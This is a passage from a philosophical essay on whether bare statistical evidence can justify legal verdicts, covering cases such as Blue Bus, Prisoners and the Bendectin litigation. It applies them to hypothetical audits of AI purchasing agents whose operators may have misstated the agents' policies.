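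But the Fleet Case doesn't lack information in the way Blue Bus does, because by stipulation there is nothing more to find. Pardo also describes the better explanation as the more likely one. If that is always so, the charge against the copy should succeed, since it is 91 percent likely to be true. If it isn't, Pardo still has to say what makes an explanation better.

### Blame, and what suspicion allows

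Lara Buchak's 2014 paper "Belief, Credence, and Norms" distinguishes believing something from being highly confident of it. In one of her examples, someone steals your phone from a seminar room while you are out. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and you know nothing relevant about either except that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. You should be about 91 percent confident that Jake took it, but it would be wrong to blame him, or to divide blame between him and Barbara in proportion to the odds. On her view, blame depends on how bad the act was and whether you believe the person did it, and this kind of evidence can justify high confidence but not belief.

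This closely describes the Fleet Case, including the percentage. It doesn't settle the Log Case, because we still need to know when a log justifies belief. Whether anyone can sensibly blame a program is a further question, but people can certainly blame an operator for misstating its policy.

High confidence may still justify measures short of blame. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, reports that American police need "reasonable suspicion" for a brief stop and search and "probable cause" for an arrest. Writers put the first standard at about 10 to 50 percent and the second at about 30 to 60 percent. Gardiner suggests that these standards work differently from those for verdicts, which is why the police may detain more suspects for a crime than could have committed it.

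Even so, a statistic doesn't justify every search. Gardiner describes police who search underage students on their way to parties because most such parties involve underage drinking, and thinks this seems wrong too. The students have a strong interest in being left alone. Inspecting a software copy's configuration usually intrudes much less, so the operator in the Fleet Case could reasonably inspect all 100 copies without accusing any of them. Likewise, the 49 percent probability of deviation in the Log Case with a 1 percent prior is too low for a civil finding but ample reason to inspect the agent's configuration.

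## Explanations that stay within probability theory

Legal probabilists, who think that proof is a matter of probability, can respond to Blue Bus and Prisoners by accepting the verdicts that seem wrong, or by arguing that the probabilities are lower or less reliable than they seem. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan published a "qualified defence" of legal probabilism in 2019, and Colyvan and Katie Steele later developed a version of the second response.

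### Accepting the verdicts

Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics alone should be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. Krauss presumes that courts should give all relevant evidence the weight it deserves, because ignoring evidence makes verdicts less accurate, and the mistakes harm victims and claimants. Krauss doesn't dispute that bare statistics fail to provide knowledge, but asks why a verdict needs it. The model civil jury instructions of four federal circuits don't mention knowledge. Krauss also doubts that anyone at risk of wrongful conviction would want courts to measure that risk by how easily an error could happen, as Pritchard proposes, instead of by how probable an error is.

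In the Fleet Case, the operator wrongly condemns nine compliant copies if it finds against all 100, and wrongly clears 91 altered copies if it finds against none. Even if condemning a compliant copy is ten times as bad as clearing an altered one, finding against all of them does slightly less harm than finding against none (90 units against 91).

Cohen objected that the rodeo organizers could sue every spectator and win every time. Krauss considers the reply that civil courts already tolerate a high rate of error across thousands of unrelated cases, and that it is hard to see why the same rate should be worse when the cases are related.

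Krauss's appeal to legal practice is less convincing. Courts accept statistics in lawsuits over toxic chemicals and employment discrimination, but mostly where claimants could not have obtained better evidence and would otherwise go without compensation. Someone who can inspect a copy's configuration can get better evidence. Krauss also declines to weigh the arguments from incentives and public legitimacy, any of which might outweigh the presumption.

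### The evidence nobody brought

David Kaye suggested in 1979 that if a party could easily have produced more informative evidence and didn't, a court may infer that the evidence might have hurt the party's case.

An accuser's silence can change the probability a great deal. Suppose that accusers in the Fleet Case can read a copy's configuration, that nine in ten of them do so before bringing a charge, and that they keep quiet if the result doesn't help them. If the copy is compliant, the accuser will certainly have no incriminating configuration to show. If it is altered, the chance of this is only 10 percent. The silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which reduces the odds that the copy is altered from 91:9 to 9.1:9, and the probability from 91 percent to just over 50 percent.

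Sullivan (2019), a law professor and not the judge in Collins, objects in *A Likelihood Story* that this reply assumes the problem away. The objection is fair for the Fleet Case, where by stipulation nothing shows which copies are altered. The accuser's silence is then equally probable whether or not the agent is altered, so the 91 percent figure does not change. Kaye's suggestion is more useful in practice. If an accuser presents 100 choices from a log of 1,000, a court should ask about the other 900. A compliant agent has about a 0.08 percent chance of picking supplier B at least 21 times in a given block of 100, but about a 0.8 percent chance of doing so in at least one of ten blocks.

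A probability can be high but rest on little evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. The probability in the Fleet Case seems to have less weight than the one in the Log Case, since nobody has observed anything the accused copy did.

Weight usually matters because further evidence can easily change a probability based on little evidence. In these two accusations, though, further evidence would change the probability by about the same amount. Suppose both accusers watch ten more purchases, the altered policy is the same in both cases, and none of the purchases is from B. The probability of deviation falls to 45 percent in the Fleet Case and 46 percent in the Log Case, because both started at odds of about 10 to 1. Someone who thinks the Fleet Case lacks weight therefore has to explain why the amount of evidence matters in itself.

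Kaye later proposed that the evidence must also be reasonably complete. Steele and Colyvan think such requirements depart from ordinary probabilistic reasoning more than necessary, because they are judgments about a probability rather than reasons to change it.

### Equal chances of what?

The probability also depends on the comparison group. Across the fleet, 91 percent of copies are altered, but suppose only two of the ten copies in the accused copy's data centre are. The smaller group seems more relevant here, but there is no general rule for choosing, and if we keep narrowing the group, we end up with only the accused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this reference class problem among the challenges for legal probabilism.

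The problem can affect priors too. In the encyclopedia's example of a blood match that 5 percent of unrelated people would share, the probability that the defendant left the stain is about 17 percent if there are 100 possible suspects and 0.2 percent if there are 10,000. Likewise, the prior in the Log Case might be 10 percent among all purchasing agents and 1 percent among those from this operator, though the likelihood ratio is 96 with either prior.

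The unsigned draft *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* raises a more basic doubt about Blue Bus, where the usual 80 percent comes from treating every bus as equally likely to have crashed. Suppose somebody has scribbled in a library book, and the only suspects are Annie, who owns 80 pens, and Bob, who owns 20. Nobody would conclude that Annie is 80 percent likely to be guilty. The culprit decided to scribble before picking up a pen, so the equal chances apply to the two people, not the 100 pens.

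The same may be true of a bus company's fault. Suppose one of the two companies has a reckless policy that gives each of its buses a 5 percent chance of crashing, each company is equally likely to be the reckless one, and exactly one bus has crashed. The probability that the larger company is responsible is only 16 percent, because a reckless company with 80 buses would typically have had about four crashes. If the policy gives each bus a 1 percent chance of crashing, the probability is about 69 percent.

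This is a good reason not to base a theory of proof on Blue Bus, but it doesn't resolve the paradox, because the draft accepts that the 96 percent in Prisoners is correct. The 91 percent in the Fleet Case is correct for the same reason, as long as the number of altered copies is all that anyone knows.

### Judging by the likelihood ratio alone

Sullivan's likelihood theory measures the strength of evidence without using prior probabilities. A court compares the most plausible story that favours the claimant with the most plausible one that favours the defendant. It finds for the claimant only if the evidence is more than k times as probable on the first story as on the second. For an ordinary civil case, k is 1. Sullivan suggests a value between 1 and 10 for the "clear and convincing" standard and 10 or more for criminal guilt, but says that researchers would have to settle the exact figures.

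A market share then proves nothing, however large it is, because it is the same whoever caused the accident and so has a likelihood ratio of 1. Sullivan accepts that a court couldn't find against a randomly chosen spectator even if 999 of the 1,000 people at the rodeo had climbed in.

The two AI accusations now come apart completely:

| | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability | Sullivan's verdict |
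|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Case | 91 to 9 | 1 | 91% | Fails even the civil standard |
| Log Case | 1 to 9 | 96 | 91% | Exceeds the suggested criminal minimum |

Sullivan drops priors on the ground that they let people's prejudices into court. A judge who uses Bayes' theorem and a 50 percent threshold needs a likelihood ratio above 9 if the prior is 10 percent, but above 99 if it is 1 percent. The log in the Log Case would be enough against an agent with the higher prior but not quite enough against one with the lower. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), a juror had told the other jurors that, in his experience, nine out of ten Mexican men were aggressive towards women. Sullivan argues that a probabilist would have to allow a juror who sincerely believed this to convict a Mexican defendant on weaker evidence.

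But a prior can also protect the innocent. In another of Sullivan's examples, only one spectator climbed in, and a ticket agent thinks she saw the defendant do it. Sullivan would find him liable if the court credits her testimony. If that testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability that he climbed in is about 0.4 percent. Similarly, if only one agent in a thousand deviates, the probability of deviation given the log in the Log Case is 9 percent, even though the log's likelihood ratio is well above 10. Relying on a survey that finds deviation to be rare isn't prejudice, and ignoring it would condemn many compliant agents.

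It is also doubtful that Sullivan has explained the intuition. He distinguishes a witness from a market share by asking how the information would have differed if the company were not responsible. That test is very close to the sensitivity condition, and a likelihood ratio of 1 mainly expresses it in numbers. Sullivan adds an objection to priors, but this doesn't explain what is wrong with relying on the count in the Fleet Case, because that count is accurate and isn't insulting to anyone.

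Wells's experiments only partly support the theory. People were much more willing to find against the bus company when a logbook recorded its bus on the road. The logbook was right 80 percent of the time and had a likelihood ratio of 4, but most people refused to rely on the tire tracks, which had the same ratio. Sullivan suggests that people could have treated the tracks either as evidence or as a prior. If so, the theory needs a rule for deciding whether a piece of information is evidence or a prior.

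That rule is hard to supply. Suppose someone starts with no idea how many copies in the fleet are altered, and treats every number from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The accused copy then has a 50 percent prior probability of being altered. Learning that 91 copies are altered raises this to 91 percent, so the count has a likelihood ratio of 91/9, or about 10.1. This makes the count evidence, and strong enough to pass Sullivan's lowest criminal threshold. Sullivan could reply that the calculation assumes a probability for each possible count, which is the kind of assumption he wants to exclude. But he allows prior probabilities when the disputed fact is itself the outcome of a random process. The count might therefore be admissible if the operator chose the 91 copies by lot, but not if an engineer chose them deliberately, even though the accuser knows equally little about the accused copy in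 both cases.

### Statistics that pile up

Ross's *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions* challenges the plausible idea that if bare statistics can't justify a verdict, adding more of them won't help. In Ross's example, the Blue Company runs 75 percent of the buses on a route and the Red Company runs the rest. Investigators find tire marks from the bus that caused an accident. Ninety percent of Blue buses have that brand of tire, compared with 5 percent of Red buses. They also find a hubcap of a kind used on 96 percent of Blue buses and 2 percent of Red buses.

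If the two features are independent within each company, the tire marks raise the odds that a Blue bus was responsible from 3:1 to 54:1, and adding the hubcap raises them to about 2,600:1. Ross thinks it would be hard to deny the injured pedestrian any compensation on this evidence, and that anyone who still hesitates can imagine more statistics of the same sort. In a criminal version, 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard, and all 100 escape. The police recapture one, and his DNA matches the main profile on a knife left at the scene, with a one in ten million chance of a coincidental match.

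Ross argues that the main theories of what statistics lack can't easily explain why these cases seem different. He says, for example, that the evidence about the buses would have been the same if a Red bus had caused the accident. This is true of the market share, but 95 percent of Red buses would have left different tire marks. The marks and the hubcap are traces of the event, with likelihood ratios of 18 and 48, so defenders of sensitivity or of Sullivan's theory can accept them and still reject the market share.

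A better test would use only the share of altered copies in each group the accused copy belongs to. Suppose 91 percent of the fleet is altered, as are 97 percent of the copies installed in March and 99 percent of the copies one particular engineer installed that month. The accused copy belongs to all three groups, so the probability that it is altered rises to 99 percent. Yet refusing to find against it seems no more absurd than refusing to convict one of 100 prisoners when 99 are guilty.

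The Log Case is more like Ross's buses. One pick of B raises a 10 percent prior only to 25 percent, and nobody would condemn an agent on that evidence. But if the picks continue at the same rate for 1,000 choices, it becomes very hard to argue that the log proves nothing just because every item in it is a statistic.

Ross has another objection to likelihood theories, mainly to the law professor Edward Cheng's version. The bus company's lawyer could say that the culprit was a Red bus with exactly those tires and that hubcap. This story fits the evidence as well as the claimant's, so the likelihood ratio returns to 1. An agent's defender could similarly say that the agent followed its claimed policy and happened to draw exactly the random numbers that produce this log. Sullivan admits that his theory doesn't settle how detailed the competing stories should be. For an agent, the natural solution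 is to compare the two policies and leave the particular random numbers out of both stories.

Ross suspects that ease of imagination, which Niedermeier and colleagues used to explain the Wells effect, also explains our reactions to these cases. A bus that skids, leaves marks and loses a hubcap makes a good story, and to believe the company innocent we have to imagine several coincidences. People make a similar mistake about lotteries. They readily say they know they won't win the New York lottery thirty years in a row, but they are less ready to say they know they will lose a single lottery with equally long odds. If this is a bias, we shouldn't trust the feeling that several statistics together are better than one equally strong statistic. But then we shouldn't trust our preference for witnesses over market shares either, since a witness also tells a good story.

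### One model and no back-up

Steele and Colyvan offer a better reason to value several kinds of statistics. They define naked statistical evidence as a single line of evidence that yields a high and precise probability from one statistical model. The model might be wrong, and the probability doesn't account for that possibility. They call this doubt meta-uncertainty. It affects all evidence, but people easily overlook it when they have an impressive figure. If the verdict rests on only one line of evidence and that line fails, nothing else supports it.

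These explanations include the doubt in the likelihood ratio by writing out the steps between the evidence and the accusation. The DNA match implicated John Puckett only if the laboratory was right about the match and the sample came from the killer. If it was as likely as not that the sample came from someone else, the ratio of 1.1 million would fall by at least half. False matches can lower it more. If laboratory errors would produce a reported match for one innocent person in 10,000, the ratio would fall to about 9,900, and it could not exceed 10,000 however rare the DNA profile was.

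Other evidence can provide back-up against only some errors. A second laboratory's report on the same sample protects against a mistake by the first laboratory, but not against contamination of the sample. A second sample protects against contamination too, but not against a flaw in the science of DNA matching.

In the Log Case, the model consists of the two policies, and the main doubt is whether a compliant agent really picks B 10 percent of the time in the situations the log covers. A true figure of 15 percent, perhaps because of a new page layout, would leave the log almost worthless:

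(0.30/0.15)^22 × (0.70/0.85)^78 ≈ 1.1

The probability of deviation would then be 11 percent, barely above the prior. Smaller errors also matter:

| How often a compliant agent really picks B | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deviation, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 91% |
| 12% | 10 | 53% |
| 15% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 18% | 0.33 | 4% |

The accuser usually won't know that the figure is wrong, only that it might be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the true figure is 15 percent, and otherwise it is 10 percent. The ratio becomes

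1 / (0.95/96 + 0.05/1.1) ≈ 18

and the probability of deviation falls from 91 percent to 67. A doubt of one in twenty has this much effect because 22 picks are about 87 times as probable for a compliant agent at 15 percent as at 10. The log that makes deviation more likely also makes it more likely that somebody measured the policy wrongly.

Steele and Colyvan expect reasonable people to disagree about how large such doubts are. If one person puts the chance that the 15 percent figure is correct at 1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent, their probabilities of deviation are 85 and 37 percent, which fall on either side of the civil threshold. One rule Steele and Colyvan consider would allow a finding only if every reasonable estimate passes the threshold. Under that rule, the accusation would fail.

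On this account, the accusation in the Log Case is more open to objection than the one in the Fleet Case. Steele and Colyvan say that random selection from a known group, as in Prisoners, is one of the rare situations with a single correct probability. If the accuser in the Fleet Case picked the copy at random, the 91 percent doesn't depend on a doubtful model. This ranking of the two cases is the reverse of what the causal and sensitivity accounts imply, and probably of what most people would say. Steele and Colyvan don't claim to have found the only problem with statistics, but anyone who thinks the charge against the copy is unfair needs a different explanation.

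Their account is still a good guide to improving the accusation in the Log Case. Collecting more purchases helps less than it seems to. With 220 picks of B in 1,000 choices, the original calculation gives a ratio of about 7 × 10^19. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the true figure is 15 percent, the ratio is only about 57 and the probability of deviation is 86 percent, less than the 91 percent that the shorter log seemed to give. All 1,000 choices depend on the same measurement, so adding more of them doesn't protect against an error in it.

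A different kind of behaviour could provide it. Suppose the altered policy also makes the agent skip price comparisons, and the record of these skips has a likelihood ratio of 10 after allowing for measurement error. If the new page layout doesn't affect how often the agent compares prices, the accuser can multiply this ratio by the 18 from the original log. The probability of deviation is then about 95 percent, with only 100 purchases.

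## Proving a changed policy and proving a deviant act

The accusation in the Log Case is that the agent ran the alternative policy. A customer who lost money on one of the 22 purchases from supplier B would also have to prove that this order went to B because of that policy. Even when the log is good evidence that the policy changed, it may be poor evidence that the change caused any given purchase.

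### Some burglary, or this one

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, draw a similar distinction for profiling evidence, which links a defendant to a crime through a stable trait common among people who commit that type of crime. They argue that such evidence may support the generic claim that a man commits burglaries without supporting the specific claim that he committed this one.

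Suppose prior offenders commit 80 percent of the burglaries in an area but make up 1 percent of its population. The usual calculation gives a suspect's criminal record a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.01, or 80. If a matching footprint had already made his guilt 50 percent probable, the record would raise that to 99 percent.

Di Bello and colleagues accept the 1 percent, because most people who are innocent of this burglary have never committed one. But the 80 percent is an average over many kinds of burglary, and prior offenders may commit a very different share of some kinds, such as daytime break-ins by skilled lock-pickers in wealthy districts. They say the likelihood ratio for this burglary is unknown unless we have reason to think the burglary is typical. They compare the record to an eyewitness identification made from an unknown distance in unknown light.

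The paper's own appendix suggests an objection. Its example has four equally common kinds of burglary, of which prior offenders commit 40, 70, 90 and 95 percent respectively. On these figures the ratio is at least 40 whichever kind this burglary was, though the paper calls it effectively undefined if we don't know the kind. A ratio of 40 would still raise the 50 percent probability based on the footprint to 98 percent. The record would be irrelevant only if prior offenders committed about 1 percent of burglaries of this kind, and the paper gives no reason to expect that. It also says at one point that the specific ratio is close to one, which is hard to reconcile with its being unknown.

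A simpler reason for caution is that a profile usually fits many people. In a town of 100,000 people with 1,000 prior offenders, a prior record raises the probability that a particular person committed this burglary from 0.001 percent to 0.08 percent.

Evidence about an agent's policy can also be used as a profile. Suppose ten agents place equal numbers of orders, and one of them runs the alternative policy, which sends 30 percent of orders to B instead of the usual 10 percent. If one of the ten bought a batch of faulty machine parts from B, the probability that it was the altered agent is 0.30/(0.30 + 9 × 0.10), or 25 percent. But if the alternative policy favours B only for stationery, the probability for an order of machine parts is 10 percent. Di Bello and colleagues are right that an average over all orders can mislead in this case.

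### Which orders would have gone elsewhere

Nobody in the Log Case doubts that the agent made all 22 purchases. The customer has to show that a particular order would not have gone to B under the claimed policy. Statisticians use the term "probability of necessity" for the probability that an effect would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both occurred.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, calculate what data can establish about this probability. They use the relative risk, which is the probability of the effect with the cause divided by its probability without it. For purchases from B, the relative risk is 0.30/0.10, or 3. They also assume that there is no confounding, which here means that the alternative policy was no more likely to be running on orders that suited B anyway. Then

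probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/relative risk = (0.30 − 0.10)/0.30 = 2/3

Of 100 typical orders, the alternative policy sends 30 to B, and the claimed policy would have sent 10. If those 10 are all among the 30, the other 20 would have gone elsewhere under the claimed policy. If none of the 10 are among the 30, all 30 would have gone elsewhere. The probability of necessity can therefore be anything from two thirds to one, and knowing the two policies isn't enough to determine its exact value.

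The figure of two thirds is exact if the alternative policy also sends to B every order that the claimed policy would have sent there. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Whether it holds depends on how the agent's software turns random numbers into choices. It holds under the Gumbel-Max rule, so the figure is two thirds. With the sorted list described earlier, none of the 22 orders would have gone to B under the claimed policy, so the figure is one.

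The agent may never have deviated, so the customer must also multiply two thirds by the 91 percent posterior. The result, about 61 percent, is the lowest probability that the alternative policy sent this order to B, and it passes the civil threshold of more likely than not.

The 61 percent figure is also a bare statistic about the purchase, because it applies equally to all 22 orders and nothing in the count distinguishes them. Customers could bring 22 separate claims and win them all, although on the Gumbel-Max rule about seven of those orders would have gone to B even if the agent deviated. The Log Case therefore contains a small Fleet Case, in which the policy change probably caused most of the purchases but nothing shows which ones.

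The accounts that favoured the log now count against the customer's claim. If this order had been one of the seven, the log would have been identical and the customer would have made the same claim, so the claim is not sensitive. Thomson's causal test gives the same result, because an order that the alternative policy diverted to B leaves the same entry as one that would have gone there anyway. Di Bello and colleagues argue that sensitivity and similar conditions give different answers for generic and specific claims, and the log supports their argument.

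Collecting more choices won't solve this. With 220 picks of B in 1,000 choices, the policy almost certainly changed, but the lowest probability for a single order rises only from 61 to 67 percent. If the alternative policy picked B 15 percent of the time, the lowest probability could never exceed one third, however long the log.

Details of the order can help. Kuroki's *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (2012) shows that bounds become narrower when researchers take account of other measured characteristics. Suppose half the orders are urgent, and the claimed policy sends 18 percent of urgent orders and 2 percent of non-urgent orders to B, while the alternative sends 30 percent of both. If the alternative policy was certainly running, the probability of necessity is at least 40 percent for an urgent purchase from B and at least 93 percent for a non-urgent one. A customer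 with a non-urgent order then has a good claim based on a fact about that order.

### More than double the risk

Courts have applied the same arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Kozinski, 1995), two children with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. About one baby in 1,000 has such a defect anyway. Kozinski held that the families had to show a rate above two in 1,000 among babies whose mothers took the drug, because only then would the drug more likely than not have caused these children's defects. None of the families' statistical experts claimed that Bendectin doubled the risk, and the families lost.

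Texas adopted a similar rule in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Havner* (1997), the case with the imagined disease that Sridharan discusses. A jury had awarded $3.75 million to the family of Kelly Havner, who was born without fingers on her right hand, but the Texas Supreme Court found the evidence that Bendectin caused her injury legally insufficient. A concurring opinion in the court's later *Bostic v. Georgia Pacific* describes the doubling rule as "a balance between the needs of our legal system and the limits of science".

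A claimant who relies on this rule uses a group statistic to prove what caused one person's illness. Courts may tolerate this because, as Kozinski said of birth defects, scientists often can't reconstruct how a particular injury happened. The operator of a purchasing agent can usually find out much more about a particular order.

The rule also makes compensation change abruptly at a relative risk of 2. At 2.1, everyone who took the drug and fell ill can recover damages, although up to 48 percent of them might have fallen ill anyway, while at 1.9 nobody can, although the drug caused at least 47 percent of the cases. Kozinski conceded in a footnote that some unfairness is inevitable when courts have to rely on probabilities. Proportional damages, as in market-share liability, would remove the abrupt change.

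A relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the drug probably wasn't the cause, although Kozinski wrote that it "actually tends to disprove legal causation". Unless the drug never prevents the illness, 1 − 1/relative risk is only a lower bound on the probability of necessity. For a rare illness and a relative risk of 1.5, that probability could be anything from one third to one. Tian and Pearl therefore call the doubling rule conservative.

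Tian and Pearl construct an example in which the difference is extreme. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 die without it, so by the usual formula, the drug caused only one in eight of the deaths among its users. When patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. The non-users who die therefore make up 14 in 1,000 of all patients, which is the number who would die if nobody took the drug. This means that no user would have died without the drug, so it caused every death among users. Tian and Pearl admit that the numbers are contrived, but the example shows how far a relative risk can be from the probability a court wants.

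The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected to the doubling rule since the late 1980s, partly because a harmful exposure may hasten an illness that would have occurred anyway. Suppose a chemical gives people a disease at 60 that they would otherwise have had at 70. By 80, the same number of people have had the disease with or without the chemical, so the relative risk is one, although every patient lost ten healthy years. The epidemiology chapter of a manual for American judges accepts that hastened illness makes the rule unreliable. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman, in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), replies that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. That would reveal the effect in this example, but each period's figure would still be an average over patients.

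A purchase can be like the hastened illness. Even if an order would have gone to B under either policy, the altered policy might have made the order larger or the price worse. The two-thirds calculation leaves out the customer's loss in such a case.

### Charges that name no particular act

The law doesn't always require an accuser to identify the act. In an example from Schauer, cameras record Susan entering a highway at 9:00 and leaving it 130 miles later at 10:45. She averaged over 74 miles an hour where the limit was 65, so she must have been speeding somewhere, though nobody can say where. Schauer suspects that most people would accept a prosecution.

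A log supports a similar charge. If the alternative policy was running, it almost certainly diverted at least one of the 22 orders to B:

| Charge | 22 picks in 100 | 220 picks in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the alternative policy | 91% | almost 100% |
| That policy diverted at least one order to B | 91% | almost 100% |
| That policy diverted this order to B | at least 61% | at least 67% |

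Schauer thinks people would be less comfortable with a case in which Susan must have either sped or ignored a stop sign, but nobody knew which. He concludes that an accuser should have to specify the type of wrong, but that the need to specify the instance is less obvious. This favours audits that compare the claimed policy with a stated alternative over audits that look for any difference from it.

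In *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough*, Di Bello proposes the general rule that evidence must be as specific as the accusation requires. Suppose a hospital assigns shifts and patients to nurses at random, and unusually many patients die under one nurse's care. If other explanations are ruled out, Di Bello thinks the figures could support a charge of exposing patients to a heightened risk, but not of causing a particular death. He tentatively suggests that civil claims may need less specific evidence than criminal ones.

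On this view, the log is well suited to a claim that the operator broke a promise about its agent's policy. Hiring statistics can similarly show that an employer discriminates without showing which applicants it rejected for that reason. The customer could also claim for the total loss without identifying the purchases that caused it. If the alternative policy was running, the agent bought from B roughly 11 to 15 more times than it would have under the claimed policy, depending on how the software samples. A claim for the loss on one particular purchase needs further evidence, such as the fact that the order wasn't urgent.

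Matching the evidence to the charge must involve more than wording, or an accuser could strengthen any weak case by making the charge vaguer. The charge in the Fleet Case is already vague, since the copy is accused only of running an altered policy, and it still seems unfair. Di Bello can explain this because he distinguishes evidence that singles out a person from evidence that singles out an event. The fleet count doesn't single out the accused copy. The log singles out the agent, but not the orders that the alternative policy diverted.

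Even a charge about policy has to specify a period. Suppose the operator updated the agent after its 50th choice, and the agent picked B 4 times before the update and 18 times after. The likelihood ratio for the whole log is still 96 in favour of the alternative policy. But the first 50 choices favour the claimed policy by about 1,300 to 1, and the last 50 favour the alternative by about 125,000 to 1. The operator probably broke its promise from the update onwards, but a customer who ordered before the update has almost no case.

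## Incentives to behave well and fairness to the accused

Enoch and colleagues value accuracy in courts over epistemic respectability, so they need another reason for courts to distrust bare statistics. Their reason is how such evidence affects people who are still deciding whether to break the law.

### Punishment that comes either way

The idea comes from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who used it in 2001 to explain why American courts mostly exclude evidence of bad character at trial but consider it at sentencing. A record of theft may well make a new theft more probable. But somebody deciding whether to steal today can't change that record, and if jurors will convict him on it anyway, he has less to lose by stealing.

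Enoch and colleagues apply this to John, who is standing outside a stadium where 98 percent of the crowd will get in without paying. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict John whether or not he buys a ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and everybody in the seats pays a $100 penalty. John then pays $120 if he buys a ticket and $100 if he climbs the fence, so the rule makes climbing $20 cheaper. It also drives away honest spectators, who can avoid the penalty only by going home. Suppose instead that courts rely on a camera that catches 60 percent of climbers and wrongly identifies 2 percent of ticket holders as climbers. Buying a ticket then costs John $22 on average, and climbing costs him $60.

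The strength of the incentive is

penalty × (chance of paying it after misconduct − chance of paying it after good conduct)

The second chance matters as much as the first, but a court that looks only at how probable the defendant's guilt is can easily overlook it. In their reply to Pardo, Enoch and Spectre claim only that relying on bare statistics weakens incentives in enough central cases to justify the accuracy courts lose by rejecting such evidence.

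The incentive argument resembles the sensitivity condition because both depend on whether John would escape punishment if he bought a ticket. John considers this before the match, and the court can consider it afterwards. Enoch and colleagues think this resemblance is why the two accounts usually agree, even though only incentives give the law a reason to act.

In the Log Case, a single check after 100 choices flags about 98 percent of agents on the alternative policy but only 0.08 percent of compliant ones, so an agent can avoid nearly all of the risk of accusation by complying. In the Fleet Case, the accuser charges the copy whatever policy it runs, so complying does not lower its risk, however large the penalty.

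The formula also handles the earlier example of a copy charged over a single purchase from B, where the accusation counted as sensitive though most of the case rested on the fleet share. That accusation gives only a weak incentive to comply, because compliance lowers the chance of a charge from 30 percent to 10. The result doesn't depend on how the agent's software turns random numbers into choices. Somebody deciding whether to install an altered policy doesn't know which numbers will come up, so the relevant chances are those over fresh draws.

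### What the bus companies would do

Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, a draft of a longer law review article, extend the argument to Blue Bus. They say that if courts accept market share as evidence, the larger company gains less by driving carefully, because it may have to pay even when it has been careful. The smaller company also has little reason to be careful, because the statistics will protect it from liability.

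A small example supports the second claim but not the first. Suppose the Blue company causes eight accidents a year when its drivers are careless, and the Red company causes two. Careful driving would halve both numbers, but it would cost Blue $240,000 a year and Red $60,000. Each accident results in $100,000 in damages, paid by whichever company the court attributes it to. The table shows how much each company gains or loses by being careful.

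| What courts rely on | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | gains $160,000 | loses $60,000 |
| A witness to every accident who is right 80 percent of the time | gains $80,000 | gains $20,000 |
| Nothing, so nobody is liable | loses $240,000 | loses $60,000 |

Under the market-share rule, Blue pays for Red's accidents as well as its own. This is hard on Blue, but it doesn't affect how careful Blue is, because Blue pays for Red's accidents whatever it does. Each accident that Blue prevents still saves it $100,000. Red never pays, so it has no reason to be careful. Relying on the witness is better than relying on the market share, because it gives both companies a reason to take care. But if there is no witness and the court refuses the statistics, neither has any reason to be careful.

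The argument works for John because the stadium will be full of gatecrashers whatever he does. A bus company, by contrast, can prevent accidents by being careful, and without an accident nobody can sue. Enoch and colleagues noticed this exception for crimes that won't happen unless the person deciding commits them. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher propose that whether courts admit statistical evidence should depend on the type of offence. This seems right, though it means that the argument may not justify excluding such evidence in the bus case, the most famous example in the literature.

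Others have since written about incentives, including Christian Dahlman in his 2020 article *Naked Statistical Evidence and Incentives for Lawful Conduct*. In *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) argue that Enoch and his co-authors make important mistakes, and that lawsuits over toxic substances provide a much better incentive-based case for accepting statistics. A plausible reason is that a factory whose emissions cause cancer can expect that nobody will ever trace a particular tumour to it, so it will never pay if courts insist on such a trace.

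The argument may also prove too much. Enoch and colleagues admit that it seems to apply to evidence of motive, since a man who stands to inherit can't change that fact by refraining from murder. Yet few people find motive evidence especially suspicious. On the other hand, the argument explains why people accept DNA evidence more easily, because criminals can rarely tell in advance whether they will leave a matching sample.

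Allen had objected that bus drivers don't think about the law of evidence while driving. Enoch (2021), in *How to Theorize about Statistical Evidence (and Really, about Everything Else)*, replies that incentives can affect behavior without anybody deliberating about them. People imitate others who have thought about the consequences, and an organization can adjust its procedures in response to costs that no single employee has in mind.

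### Whose incentives?

This reply matters for AI agents, which may not deliberate about penalties. A purchasing agent with a fixed policy has no money to lose, and the risk of being accused won't change its behaviour. If its developer trains it further using penalties as feedback, its policy will move away from the penalised behaviour, whether or not it reasons about being caught. Such training could teach it to comply if the penalties were based on logs, but not if they were based on the fleet share, since every copy would then receive the same penalty whatever it did.

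The operator is usually a better target, because it chooses the policy, earns the money and can pay damages. In the Fleet Case, the number of altered copies is a bare statistic about any one copy, but it is a record of what the operator did. If the operator has to pay $1,000 for each altered copy, it owes $91,000 and saves $1,000 every time it repairs one, even if nobody else ever learns which copies were altered. The form of the penalty still matters. If the operator instead had to pay for all 100 copies whenever more than half were altered, it would gain nothing from the first 40 repairs.

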